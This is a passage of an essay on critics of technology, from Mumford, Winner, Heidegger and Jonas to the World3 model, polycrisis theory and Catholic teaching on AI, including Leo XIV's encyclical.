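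The American philosopher Andrew Feenberg concluded from such cases, in *Questioning Technology* (1999), that several designs usually work well enough and that the choice between them is political, reflecting who has influence over it. He gave the example of steamboat boilers, which killed thousands of people in the United States before Congress imposed effective safety rules in 1852. Owners had complained about the cost, but after the rules took effect, engineers came to see safety as part of what makes a boiler good, and nobody now considers an unsafe boiler efficient. Feenberg also described how the French state gave millions of households a terminal, the Minitel, for looking up information, and how users made it a place to chat and flirt.

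Feenberg's reply to Ellul is strong on design but weaker on the direction of a whole society. Cyclists shaped the bicycle, and Minitel users found a better use for a machine they already had, but neither group decided how much of life should depend on rapid transport or networks. Feenberg wants wider democratic control over such decisions. His examples make this plausible but do not show that it can work on the scale of a whole society.

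### A machine made of people

Mumford (1964) argued in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* that two kinds of technology have coexisted since the late Stone Age. The authoritarian kind serves a central system and is immensely powerful. The democratic kind consists of crafts and small tools under their users' control, and is weaker but more adaptable. In the first volume of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967), Mumford traced the authoritarian kind to what he called the megamachine, whose parts were human beings. To build a pyramid, a king needed thousands of labourers who would obey exact orders, scribes to pass the orders on, and a religion that made his commands sacred.

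Mumford pointed to the Third Dynasty of Ur as evidence that divine kings and great public works went together. It was a time of vigorous building, and every king except the founder claimed to be a god. The second volume, *The Myth of the Machine* (1970), added the calendar, written records, the division of labour and organised conquest. Mumford thought the arrangement had returned with nuclear weapons, space rockets and computers, and with scientists in place of the priests. In his view, it now relied less on force than on a bribe, which gave people comfort as long as they wanted only what the system supplied.

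Mumford's term "megamachine" is loose enough to fit almost any large organisation, including welcome ones such as a vaccination service. But it leaves more room for choice than Ellul's "technique" does, because a machine made of people stops when they refuse to work in it. Mumford suggested that people could use the leisure that machines had given them for something other than more machines, and he ended the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine* by saying that the prison gates would open once people chose to walk out. He said less about the problem of competition between a country that leaves the megamachine and neighbours that stay in it.

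### Winner's test

The American political theorist Langdon Winner tied these arguments more closely to things that researchers can observe. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) distinguished apparatus (the physical devices) from techniques and organisations, so that one can ask which of these is supposed to be out of control. He also proposed a mechanism, reverse adaptation, which an extract published by Mars Hill Audio explains as people adjusting their ends to suit the available means. An organisation in this condition looks for missions that match its equipment, influences the bodies that regulate it and encourages the needs it serves. The company with the AI companion would be an example if it had set out to relieve loneliness, and then adopted minutes of use as its goal because its software could count them.

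The thesis is testable because it predicts that the means come first and the goal changes afterwards. Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* describes a case that fits. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvested tomatoes but bruised the fruit. Plant breeders then produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes. The machine was economical only on large farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

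In the tomato case, people adapted their aims to a machine, but this does not prove that technology was following a logic of its own. The big growers changed the tomato because they profited from the change, which is the explanation Marx would have given. Winner accepted that it is wise to look beyond a device to the economic system around it. Supporting autonomy in the stronger sense would require cases in which people kept adapting to a technology that no powerful group still wanted. Winner also criticised studies like that of the bicycle for following the groups that had a say in the design and overlooking those that had none. The tomato pickers, thousands of whom lost their jobs, had no say in the design of the machine.

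### The politics of the critics

Heidegger joined the Nazi Party in 1933, shortly after he became rector of Freiburg University, and remained a member until 1945. His private notebooks, which began to appear in 2014, contain antisemitic passages, some of which associate Jews with calculation. In 1953 he published lectures from 1935 in which he praised the "inner truth and greatness" of National Socialism. In the printed text, he explained in brackets that this greatness lay in the encounter between modern man and global technology.

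Heidegger's Nazism does not make his description of the Rhine any less accurate, but it does show how little his theory helped him to recognise a murderous movement. At one point, his moral failure is also a flaw in his argument. He writes in the 1954 essay that agriculture is now a mechanised food industry. In a 1949 lecture from which the essay grew, he had added that this was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. By equating the two, his theory leaves out what makes the gas chambers a crime.

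Nazi ideology was also compatible with a love of machines. *Reactionary Modernism*, by the American historian Jeffrey Herf (1984), showed that many German nationalists rejected the Enlightenment and parliamentary government but were enthusiastic about modern technology. Herf included Spengler among them, as well as Friedrich Georg Jünger's brother Ernst, who wrote about mechanised war as a spiritual experience. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, praised a romanticism of steel. Their example is a problem for the idea that a sense of common purpose will restrain technology, because Nazi Germany had such a purpose, at least for those it counted as members, and used it to build rockets.

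Opponents of the far right also argued that technology had become autonomous. Ellul lost his university post under the Vichy government and helped Jews escape arrest. Before the United States entered the war, Mumford urged it to fight Hitler, and he later opposed the nuclear arms race.

### Kaczynski, Joy and Kingsnorth

Ellul's most notorious reader was Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. In September 1995 *The Washington Post* printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, after he promised to stop killing if a major newspaper published it. The political theorist Sean Fleming studied Kaczynski's papers and found that he took much of his theory of technology from Ellul. Kaczynski argued in the manifesto that modern technology is a single system. People could not keep modern medicine and give up the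 rest, because medicine depends on chemistry, computers and a rich economy. He concluded that reform was useless and that revolutionaries had to destroy the whole system.

Ellul would have recognised the description, but he was a Christian who thought that violence only binds people more tightly to the necessity they want to escape. His theory also offers little hope to a revolutionary. If technique advances through small improvements by thousands of anonymous people, survivors of a revolution who remembered what engines could do would start again.

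Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read part of Theodore Kaczynski's manifesto in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and found it persuasive before he saw who had written it. The passage describes a society so dependent on its machines' decisions that turning them off would be suicide. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, Joy warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He argued that their products might copy themselves, and that a small group could misuse them without the rare materials or large plants that nuclear weapons require. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research, and was encouraged by the American decision to renounce biological weapons. His warning depends on what particular inventions can do, rather than on Heidegger's view of the world or a decline of the West. Joy also assumed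 that researchers could agree to stop, which Ellul would have doubted.

Kingsnorth returns to the older argument in *Against the Machine*. He draws heavily on Mumford for his idea of the Machine and to a lesser extent on Spengler for his account of a dying culture, although Mumford believed that people could walk out of the Machine and Spengler called optimism cowardice. Kingsnorth also wonders whether AI might be a spiritual power entering the world through human inventions. Heidegger had ruled this out when he wrote that there is "no demonry of technology". In practice Kingsnorth sides with Mumford. He recommends a kind of asceticism, in which some people give up digital technology altogether and others choose which devices to accept and keep to that choice. A family can do this, but its bank, school and doctor may all assume that it owns a smartphone.

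## How did a complaint about culture become a forecast of catastrophe?

Carlyle, Weber and Heidegger feared that people would go on living, often in comfort, without knowing what for. None of them predicted that technology would kill everyone. That prediction required two fairly recent beliefs, first that the human species could disappear for good, and then that people could bring this about themselves.

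### When extinction became thinkable

Stories about the end of the world are ancient, but in most of them the end has a meaning, such as a final judgement, and something of value survives. Human extinction would instead leave a universe with nobody to find meaning in it. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), an article drawn from his book *X-Risk*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan argues that ancient philosophers did not entertain this idea because they believed nature eventually restores whatever it loses. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote of humankind perishing, but he expected the loss to be made good in time. Seventeenth-century astronomers accepted that planets could perish, but assumed humanlike beings lived on many others.

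Moynihan places the change between the 1750s and the 1770s. Huge bones from Siberia and America had led naturalists to wonder whether whole species had died out, and in the 1770s the philosopher Baron d'Holbach wrote that our species would disappear forever with the Earth. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a pandemic kills humanity while the rest of nature continues. Moynihan credits a Russian prince, Vladimir Odoevsky, with first imagining humans causing their own extinction. In 1844 Odoevsky described an overcrowded humanity that uses up its resources and blows itself up.

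The philosopher Émile Torres (2024), in *Human Extinction*, also starts with the Greeks but puts the turning points later. In *We're all gonna die!* (2023), a summary for general readers in Salon, Torres dates serious belief in natural extinction to the 1850s. Physicists had just discovered the second law of thermodynamics and concluded that the Sun would burn out, while Christianity, which had made human extinction inconceivable, was losing influence among educated people. The two histories differ mainly because Moynihan looks for the first person to state an idea, whereas Torres asks when many people accepted it and had scientific grounds for doing so.

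According to Torres, people thought after Hiroshima that atomic bombs might ruin civilisation, but they still assumed that humanity would survive. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was two and a half times as powerful as expected, and scientists detected its fallout in India, Europe, Australia and North America. That December, Bertrand Russell told a radio audience of about eight million that a war with many such bombs would bring "universal death".

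Russell probably overstated the danger. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that soot from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. That would be more deaths than in any past catastrophe, but some people would survive.

### Anders and the limits of imagination

Günther Anders, who studied with Husserl and Heidegger and fled Germany in 1933, thought the atomic bomb had exposed a flaw in human beings. In *The Obsolescence of Human Beings* (1956), he argued that people can now make far more than they can imagine, and can imagine more than they can feel. He called this the Promethean gap, after the Titan who stole fire from the gods. A person can mourn one death and perhaps picture ten, but an airman can kill a hundred thousand people without feeling anything in proportion. Anders thought some effects are too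 large to register, just as some sounds are too faint to hear. He called his contemporaries utopians in reverse because they could not imagine the world they were making.

On this account, catastrophe does not require wicked people. Anders's favourite example was Claude Eatherly, who flew the weather plane ahead of the Hiroshima bomber and later committed petty crimes and spent time in psychiatric hospitals. Anders exchanged letters with him and regarded his breakdown as a sane response to the bombing. But the journalist William Bradford Huie investigated Eatherly's life and doubted that remorse had caused his troubles.

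Psychologists have found better evidence for Anders's claim that feeling does not grow with the number of victims. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people five dollars and invited them to donate some of it to famine relief. Those who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about millions gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. But the donors were reacting to hunger, which is much older than any machine, so technology seems to have made an old weakness more dangerous rather than created a new one.

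Anders wanted people to train their imaginations until their fear matched the danger. Campaigners against nuclear tests found an easier way to make people worry. From 1958, scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected thousands of children's milk teeth and showed that radioactive strontium from the tests was building up in them. Parents could worry about this without picturing the end of the world. Worry about fallout helped produce the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up testing in the atmosphere.

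### Jonas's rule

Hans Jonas, another former student of Heidegger, tried to turn fear into a rule for making decisions. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he observed that traditional ethics dealt mostly with neighbours and contemporaries, whereas technology now affects people who do not yet exist and cannot object. Nobody can predict these distant effects reliably, so decision-makers will usually face conflicting forecasts. Jonas held that they should give more weight to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss.

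He argued that evolution takes steps small enough for its mistakes to be tolerable, while engineers take large steps that leave little time to correct mistakes. Technical projects also gather momentum, so people who freely take the first step may not be free to refuse the next. His main argument was that nobody may stake the whole of humanity to make life better, because humanity can do without the improvement. He accepted that almost every decision puts other people's interests at risk, and that a statesman may even stake his nation's existence to save it from destruction.

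Jonas wanted to protect what he called the essence of humanity as well as its existence. He would have counted it as a catastrophe if engineers bred a contented population that could no longer take responsibility for anything, even if nobody died. Anders had explained how people could destroy themselves without meaning to, and Jonas applied the same rule to the older fear of an empty life as to the fear of extinction.

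The standard objection to such a rule is that it forbids everything. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing because every course of action carries some risk, including doing nothing. A country that closes its nuclear power stations, for example, may burn more coal. Jonas answered the objection by limiting his rule to cases where humanity as a whole is at stake. In all other cases, he allowed people to weigh gains against losses. He also allowed them to take great risks to avert a greater evil.

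This answer works for vaccines and bridges, but it does not help when both choices might end in disaster. For example, one scientist may predict catastrophe from a warming climate while another predicts it from spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, multiplying it by a probability of one in ten or one in a billion gives the same infinite result, so the rule cannot rank the options. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule, which applies only when the threats are realistic, nobody has reliable probabilities, and people care little about the gains they would give up. His rule is more workable, but someone still has to decide which threats are realistic.

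Acting on the worse forecast can also do terrible harm. In 1976 and 1977 the Indian government, fearing the effects of population growth, sterilised more than eight million people, many under pressure or by force. In *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of *X-Risk*, Harper (2021) points to a dark history of ideas about preventing human extinction. Jonas himself suggested that a well-intentioned tyranny might impose the necessary sacrifices better than a democracy could.

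### The Club of Rome's model

The Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei and the Scottish chemist Alexander King founded the Club of Rome in 1968 to study global problems together. In a 1970 proposal, the planner Hasan Özbekhan listed 49 "continuous critical problems" and argued that they formed a single interconnected problem, the "problematique", which governments could not solve one piece at a time. His list included hunger and pollution, but also alienation and the decline of traditional values. Members found the proposal too vague and turned instead to Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who simulated factories and cities on computers. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and their colleagues then built a model called World3, which left out problems that were hard to quantify, such as alienation, and published its results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

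World3 has five main variables: population, industrial capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two feedback loops drive growth. A larger population has more children, and more factories produce more equipment for building factories. Other loops work against growth because people die, machines wear out, and hunger and pollution raise the death rate.

Growth overshoots its limits because their effects are delayed. If people felt the limits at once, growth might level off without a collapse. In World3, persistent pollutants take about twenty years to have their effect, and children born in good years still need food when conditions worsen. Moynihan notes in *The Classification of Humankind, and the Birth of Population Science* that Thomas Malthus had already described populations that overshoot their means of subsistence, but was so sure they would grow again that he did not worry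 about extinction.

The standard run of the model ends in collapse because resources become harder to extract. The modellers assumed that extraction takes 5 per cent of industrial capital while at least 60 per cent of the original resources remain, 10 per cent when half remain and 50 per cent when 30 per cent remain. They also assumed that three units of the capital not used for extraction produce one unit of output a year, and that capital lasts 14 years on average.

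Suppose a society has 100 units of capital and invests 30 per cent of its output, a round figure for illustration. While extraction takes 5 units of capital, the other 95 produce about 31.7 units of output, of which 9.5 become new capital. About 7.1 units wear out, so the stock grows by 2.4. When extraction takes 50 units, output falls to 16.7 and investment to 5, but 7.1 units still wear out, so the stock shrinks by 2.1. The loop that drove growth then works in reverse, because a society with less capital can invest less the next year. Farms lose fertiliser and machinery, and population falls some time later. When the team doubled the initial resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead.

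In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), the economist William Nordhaus argued that Forrester had not derived the relationships in his earlier version of the model from data, and had left out prices and continuing technological progress. When copper becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, so manufacturers use less of it or switch to aluminium, and mining companies look for new deposits. In 1992 Nordhaus estimated that scarce resources and pollution control would slow economic growth by only a quarter to a third of a percentage point a year.

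The Meadows team had tried better technology in several runs, but mostly as a single large improvement, which steady growth eventually cancels out. The dispute therefore depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. If output grows by 3 per cent a year and resource use per unit of output falls by 1 per cent, total use still doubles about every 35 years, but if use per unit falls by about 3 per cent a year, total use hardly changes. So far efficiency has not kept up, since the world now extracts more than three times as much material each year as in 1970, although this does not mean that resources are close to running out.

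Several researchers have compared World3's output with real-world data. Graham Turner (2008) found that data for 1970 to 2000 fitted the standard run well. Gaya Herrington (2021) found that more recent data fitted two other runs best. One starts with twice the standard run's resources and ends in collapse from pollution, and the other has rapid technological progress and a milder decline. The run that leads to a stable world fitted worst. Arjuna Nebel and colleagues (2023) adjusted the model's parameters to match recent data and again obtained overshoot and collapse, with peaks a few years later than in the standard run.

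World3, a model from 1972, tracked population and industry for decades, which is impressive. But Herrington's two best-fitting runs hardly differ until about 2020, so most of the available data fit a collapse and a milder decline about equally well. The best fit has also moved from the standard run towards one with more resources, as Nordhaus would have expected. Nebel and colleagues kept the basic structure that produces overshoot, so their result does not test that structure independently. A lasting worldwide fall in industrial output per person would support World3, unless a war or a pandemic caused it.

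### From risk society to polycrisis

The World3 team treated pollution as a quantity, while the German sociologist Ulrich Beck asked who was responsible for it. His *Risk Society* appeared in German in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. Beck argued that industrial societies used to quarrel over how to share wealth, but increasingly did so over the dangers created by producing it. People cannot see or smell radiation, so they depend on experts, some of whom work for the industries that cause the danger. Beck used the term "organised irresponsibility" for situations in which nobody is guilty, as when a hundred factories each keep within the legal limit and the forest dies anyway.

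Beck suggested a practical test: a danger has outgrown society's means of handling it if private insurers will not cover it. The United States Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability in 1957 because insurers would not accept the full risk. Beck's claim that "smog is democratic" was less convincing. Fallout from Chernobyl did cross borders and class lines, but rich people can usually move away from a polluted district, and Beck admitted that poverty attracts risks.

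In *Terre-Patrie* (1993), the French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern used the word "polycrisis" for a situation in which problems depend on one another, so no single problem is the vital one. The historian Adam Tooze popularised the word in 2022, and it dominated the World Economic Forum at Davos in January 2023.

Lawrence and colleagues defined "polycrisis" more exactly. They compare a system to a ball in a basin. Slow stresses, such as growing debts or a warming climate, make the basin shallower. A fast trigger then knocks the ball out, though it might have done little harm when the basin was deep. In the 2008 financial crisis, the stresses were a huge trade in opaque mortgage securities and the close ties between banks, and the trigger was the collapse of Lehman Brothers. A crisis can spread by adding to the stresses in another system or by triggering a crisis there. The Cascade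 Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) recommends mapping domino effects and feedbacks separately.

Mark, Holder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding polycrisis*, object that societies change constantly and may have no equilibrium to leave. They define a crisis as a period of high and generally rising risk that demands urgent decisions. The Cuban missile crisis meets this definition even though no nuclear war followed, whereas Lawrence and colleagues require actual harm. Actual harm is easier to check, but requiring it means that a crisis can be identified only after people have begun to suffer.

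Lawrence and colleagues also distinguish crises from bad conditions that last. They point out that slavery and imperialism caused immense suffering because they were stable. The comfortable, purposeless society that Weber feared would not be a crisis by their definition either. They treat culture mainly as a cause of instability. For example, they suggest that economic turmoil helps nationalist leaders gain power, and that these leaders then damage trade and worsen the turmoil.

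### The shock of 2022

The food and energy shock of 2022 is a good case for this kind of analysis. Several stresses were already present. Russia and Ukraine supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports, European industry relied on Russian gas, and many poor countries had borrowed heavily during the pandemic. Russia invaded Ukraine in February and blockaded its ports, and in March the United Nations' index of food prices reached a record. Russia also cut its gas deliveries to Europe, so the same war triggered crises in both food and energy.

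The energy crisis then made the food crisis worse. Manufacturers use natural gas to produce nitrogen fertiliser, and many European plants cut output because gas had become too expensive. European buyers also outbid poorer countries for shipped gas, and Pakistan, which could not get enough, had long power cuts. These were domino effects, in which harm passed from one system to the next without feeding back.

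Export bans did create a feedback loop. Indonesia stopped exporting palm oil in April 2022, and India stopped most wheat exports in May. Each ban protected consumers at home but raised prices abroad, which gave other governments a reason to impose bans too. But the loop did not keep escalating. Indonesia lifted its ban after less than four weeks, as storage tanks filled up and farmers protested. In July, Turkey and the United Nations negotiated an agreement that reopened Ukrainian ports, and by December world food prices were slightly lower than a year earlier. However, the United Nations estimated that about 735 million people went hungry in 2022, roughly as many as in 2021 and over 120 million more than in 2019.

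### Is it only a buzzword?

The American political scientist Daniel Drezner (2023), in *Are we headed toward a “polycrisis”?*, calls the term a buzzword that distracts more than it adds. He suspects that people use it to talk about climate change without boring their audience, and he sees in it the old Malthusian fear of running out of resources. He also worries that diagrams full of arrows make people feel helpless. The buzzword charge is fair to much of the talk at Davos. Aeon's *The case for polycrisis as a keyword of our interconnected times* applies the term to the whole present epoch, which is so broad that no event could disprove it. The charge is less fair to Lawrence and colleagues, who specify the causal links a researcher would have to find.

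Drezner's more serious objection is that believers in a polycrisis say the world's systems are too complex to predict, yet predict that crises will make one another worse. He gives two examples of one crisis easing another. China's "zero-Covid" lockdowns reduced its demand for goods and so held down inflation elsewhere, and a mild winter, probably connected with climate change, weakened the effect of Russia's gas cuts on Europe. The European example is convincing, but the Chinese one is more doubtful because the lockdowns also closed factories and delayed shipments, which pushed prices up.

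Two examples cannot show how often crises relieve one another, but the other side has no such count either. *Towards a theory of coupled sociopolitical events* (Bertolami and Elísio, 2025) offers equations that connect wars, pandemics and inequality with damage to the Earth, but it sets the initial strength of each event arbitrarily on a scale from 0 to 5. Nordhaus's complaint about measurement without data applies to these equations too.

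Drezner also compares the early 2020s with the early 1920s, when a European war, a pandemic and high inflation had likewise left democracies turning inward. He takes the similarity as a sign that the polycrisis may be nothing new, but acknowledges that the world turned much darker in the 1930s.

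## What does the Catholic critique of technology say about AI?

Jonas wanted to protect the essence of humanity, but people who disagree about how to live will also disagree about what that essence is. The Catholic Church has a settled answer. It teaches that God made human beings in his own image, so their worth does not depend on what they can do. The Church therefore judges technology by its effect on people. Popes have applied this teaching to industry since *Rerum Novarum* in 1891. Their more recent account of technology owes a great deal to Romano Guardini, a priest born in Verona in 1885 and raised in Germany.

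### Guardini on power

Guardini taught in Berlin until the Nazi government abolished his chair in 1939. *The End of the Modern World* (1950) grew out of lectures he gave to students after the war. He argued that modern Europeans had treated every gain in power as progress, assuming that more energy and output would necessarily bring security and better values. He thought people had not been trained to use power well, because conscience and responsibility had not grown along with technical skill. The main task of the coming age, he thought, would be to control power rather than increase it.

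This is almost exactly the power premise, yet Guardini did not think power was evil. In a talk on his work, Roberts quotes a passage from *Power and Responsibility* (1951) in which Guardini says that humans resemble God in their capacity for power. On that view, people who renounced power altogether would give up part of their humanity. In letters from Lake Como in the 1920s, Guardini had mourned the sailing boat, which needs a crew that understands the wind, and disliked the motor ship, whose engine makes the wind almost irrelevant. Heidegger later used a windmill to draw a similar contrast. But Guardini ended the letters by telling his readers not to cling to the old world but to become people who could master the new one.

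In some fields people have learned to use power well. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that an airline passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Accident investigators, checklists and strict rules probably reduced the risk more than any improvement in pilots' consciences, so the training Guardini wanted may be largely a matter of institutions. However, airlines could learn from crashes because the rest of the world survived them, and that method fails if people cannot recover from the first serious accident.

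Guardini influenced Pope Francis. In 1986 Francis, then Jorge Bergoglio, went to Germany to work on a doctorate about Guardini, which he never finished. Farrell's *The Road Not Taken by Pope* quotes the biographer Austen Ivereigh on a 1989 lecture in Buenos Aires, in which Bergoglio cited both of Guardini's books and called him "the prophet of post-modernity". Francis's encyclical on the environment, *Laudato Si'*, cites *The End of the Modern World* at least five times, according to Catholic News Agency's *The one theologian you need to know about when reading Laudato Si'*.

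### The technocratic paradigm

In *Laudato si*, an encyclical (a papal letter with high teaching authority), Francis (2015) quoted Guardini's line that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well". He wrote that people used to take what nature offered, but now treat it as shapeless material and try to extract everything they can from it. They have extended this method to one another and to the running of societies, and the economy adopts each new technique for profit. Francis called this the technocratic paradigm, in which efficiency, control and profit decide personal, social and economic questions.

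Guardini had written mostly about "man", whereas Francis wrote more about the owners of technology. Francis argued that technical products are not neutral, because they shape how people live in ways that suit powerful groups, much as Winner had said of the tomato harvester. His claim is easier to test than Guardini's, since a researcher can find out who paid for a design and who gained from it.

R. R. Reno, the editor of *First Things*, thought the letter might be the most anti-modern encyclical since Pius IX condemned a list of modern errors in 1864. An essay in *The New Atlantis* replies that Francis rejected one philosophy about science and technology, rather than modern life or science as such. The text mostly supports this reply. Francis admired aircraft and skyscrapers, welcomed modern medicine and said that nobody was proposing a return to the Stone Age. He was less clear about how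 much choice people have over technology. In paragraph 108 he wrote that it is now inconceivable to use technology as a mere instrument, a view close to Ellul's. Four paragraphs later he wrote that people are free to limit and direct technology, citing cooperatives of small producers that adopt cleaner methods.

Eight years later, Francis (2023) extended the diagnosis to AI in *Laudate Deum*, a shorter text on the climate crisis. He wrote that the latest technologies start from the idea of a human being without limits, and that the technocratic paradigm thus "monstrously feeds upon itself". He did not say how the paradigm reinforces itself. Perhaps each success in AI makes unlimited growth seem more believable, and this belief attracts money for the next system. The second step is doubtful, because investors can fund AI purely for the return, without any opinion about human limits.

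Two Vatican departments then addressed AI directly in *Antiqua et nova* (2025). It argues that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, because human intelligence belongs to a creature with a body, relationships and an openness to truth. It also discusses schools, hospitals and autonomous weapons. On weapons, it says that researchers' concern about an "existential risk" to humanity deserves serious attention. This concern does not depend on the document's account of intelligence, since a weapon that picks its own targets is dangerous whether or not it thinks.

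### Leo on who decides

Leo XIV went much further in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). It is 42,300 words long, according to Semafor's *Pope calls for ‘disarming’ of AI in first encyclical* (2026). Leo presented it in Rome alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies what happens inside AI models.

Leo applies the technocratic paradigm to digital companies in paragraphs 92 to 96. He worries that efficiency and profit become the measure of everything, while private firms acquire a kind of power that used to belong to states. DT Next's *Pope Leo XIV's defense of humanity* cites the encyclical's example of health data. A company that collects medical records from poor regions in the name of aid or research can later influence which medicines get developed and who receives them first, even if nobody intends harm and every patient has signed a form.

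Leo writes in paragraph 98 that AI systems are "cultivated" more than built. Engineers design a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until a modern language model's output improves, rather than writing the rules it follows. Afterwards they can explain only part of what the numbers do. The idea that AI is cultivated is familiar in the industry. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Olah is fond of saying such systems are grown more than built. This strengthens the power premise, because neither the makers nor the users of the technology fully understand it.

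In paragraph 107 Leo argues that better alignment methods, the solution a narrow account would suggest, are not enough if a few people choose the morality. Suppose the company learns to control its AI companion perfectly. The companion never lies or encourages self-harm, and it follows the company's view of what a good friend says to a woman thinking of leaving her husband. Several million people then get the same advice, approved by a dozen employees in one office.

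This is one of Leo's best arguments, and it does not depend on theology. But it doesn't settle who should choose. Leo does not think a vote makes a moral rule true, so he can't simply hand the decision to a majority. The Catholic principle of subsidiarity holds that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do for itself. Under this principle, families and schools could set many of the companion's rules, within limits fixed by law. They would gain real control only if the company let them change more than the companion's tone of voice.

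In paragraph 106, Leo also asks for a slower pace. The companion's directors wanted that too, but their rivals would not wait. A general appeal to slow down does not solve that problem, although it might help a government that wanted to make every company wait.

The encyclical's best-known demand, in paragraph 110, is that AI must be "disarmed". Leo condemns the use of AI in warfare and, according to Where Peter Is' *Leo's First Encyclical*, says that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable. He also means that AI must be freed from purposes that turn it into an instrument of domination or exclusion. This wider meaning suits his argument about private power, but it makes the demand harder to apply. Inspectors can in principle check whether a drone chooses its own targets, but they would struggle to agree on when a hiring program had been disarmed.

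Despite these criticisms, Leo calls AI a valuable tool and says that technology can heal, teach and connect people. He offers Catholics a choice between two building projects in the Bible, rather than a vote for or against technology. The first is the tower of Babel, which its builders undertook out of pride, and the second is the wall of Jerusalem, which the city's families rebuilt under Nehemiah, each repairing its own section. Leo's critique concerns civilisation as a whole because he thinks that technical power, economic incentives and a mistaken idea of the human person reinforce one another. Unlike Spengler, he thinks people can still build something else.

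### Work, companionship and the wish to have no limits

Leo XIV's treatment of work is the part of the encyclical closest to Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*. Leo XIII defended private property but insisted that a wage must be enough to live on, even if a desperate worker would accept less. Leo XIV says that the pursuit of greater profits "cannot justify choices that systematically sacrifice jobs". In paragraph 150 he also quotes *Antiqua et nova* on a less obvious harm, which is that companies often make workers adapt to the speed of machines, so technology meant to remove dull tasks can leave them with less skill and under more surveillance.

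The sentence about jobs is open to challenge. Around 1900 about four in ten American workers farmed, and now fewer than two in a hundred do, largely because farmers bought machines to save money. Few people would want to reverse that change, though the labourers who lost their jobs often suffered badly. Leo makes a stronger case when he describes the people AI already depends on. Millions of poorly paid workers label data and look at disturbing material so that others don't have to, and children mine some of the minerals in the hardware. Journalists and labour inspectors can check these factual claims.

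Leo asks for age limits to address dependence, and wants companies to answer for their products so that parents do not carry the whole burden. *Antiqua et nova* had discussed artificial friends the year before, and held that nobody should present AI as a person because it can only simulate a relationship. A company could obey this rule by having its companion state that it is a program, but lonely users might still become just as attached to it.

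The deepest disagreement is over transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Leo warns against a culture in which people see themselves as projects to optimise. He argues that dignity comes before any ability and that limits can be good for people. He writes that an error is something to correct in an algorithm, but in a person it can start a profound change.

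Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk is now standard, helped to found the transhumanist movement. In a 2002 paper he classed as an existential catastrophe any future in which humanity survived but could never develop into something "posthuman". On that view, a permanent worldwide ban on redesigning human beings would be a disaster. Leo might welcome such a ban, even though both men could support the same appeal against extinction. Leo's position also depends on distinguishing healing from enhancement, and some cases don't fit clearly into either category. For example, the Church supports vaccination, which gives a healthy child a resistance to disease that she was not born with.

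### What the critics say

Readers disagree about the encyclical's tone. In *A.I. and the human person*, the theologian Massaro (2026) calls its judgements measured. *The Atlantic*, as quoted by Semafor, wrote that Leo tries to balance alarm with hope "but lands firmly on one side". In *Magnifica Humanitas*, a column in the Philippine newspaper SunStar named after the encyclical, Soto thinks Leo may underestimate the benefits of AI by dwelling on lost jobs, manipulation and war.

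Soto's main complaint is that the encyclical offers principles but little practical guidance for lawmakers and engineers. DT Next's writer, who has proposed a United Nations agency to regulate AI, reads the same text as a detailed programme. Leo does name several instruments, including independent audits, transparent algorithms and ways to appeal against decisions. He does not say who would appoint the auditors or what would happen to a company that failed an audit. A pope may reasonably leave such details to others, but they are the subject of the hardest disputes about AI policy.

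Economists have a different objection. Nordhaus complained in 2015 that Francis had blamed markets for pollution in *Laudato si* without seeing that they could cure it. Factories pollute because it costs them nothing, so a carbon tax would give them a financial reason to stop. Leo is open to the same criticism, since a law that made companies pay for the harm their AI systems cause would give them an incentive to make those systems safer. His demand for accountability points towards such a law. But courts can put a price on financial losses much more easily than on harms such as a teenager not forming friendships.

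Believers as well as secular readers raise the objection about theology. Hanby, in *The Gospel of Creation and the Technocratic Paradigm*, warns that people who do not see themselves as creatures will inevitably see nature as something to use. John Milbank and Adrian Pabst say something similar about liberal politics. If Hanby is right, a secular reader who borrows the diagnosis without the doctrine of creation has missed the point. But many atheists have loved rivers and forests for their own sake, so "inevitably" is too strong.

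Jacques Maritain, a Catholic philosopher, met this problem in the 1940s, when the United Nations was drafting its declaration of human rights. He reported that people from opposed traditions could agree on a list of rights, provided nobody asked them why. Secular readers can likewise accept much of Leo's argument without sharing his reasons, including what he says about private power, hidden labour and the few people who choose a machine's morality. They can also accept that a person's worth does not depend on ability, although some philosophers, such as Peter Singer, reject this. It is harder to persuade them that human limits are a gift. Michael Sandel attempted a secular version of this idea in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), where he argued that parents who design their children lose the habit of accepting them as they are. That is a reason for caution about designing children,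 but it hardly applies to an adult who wants a better memory.

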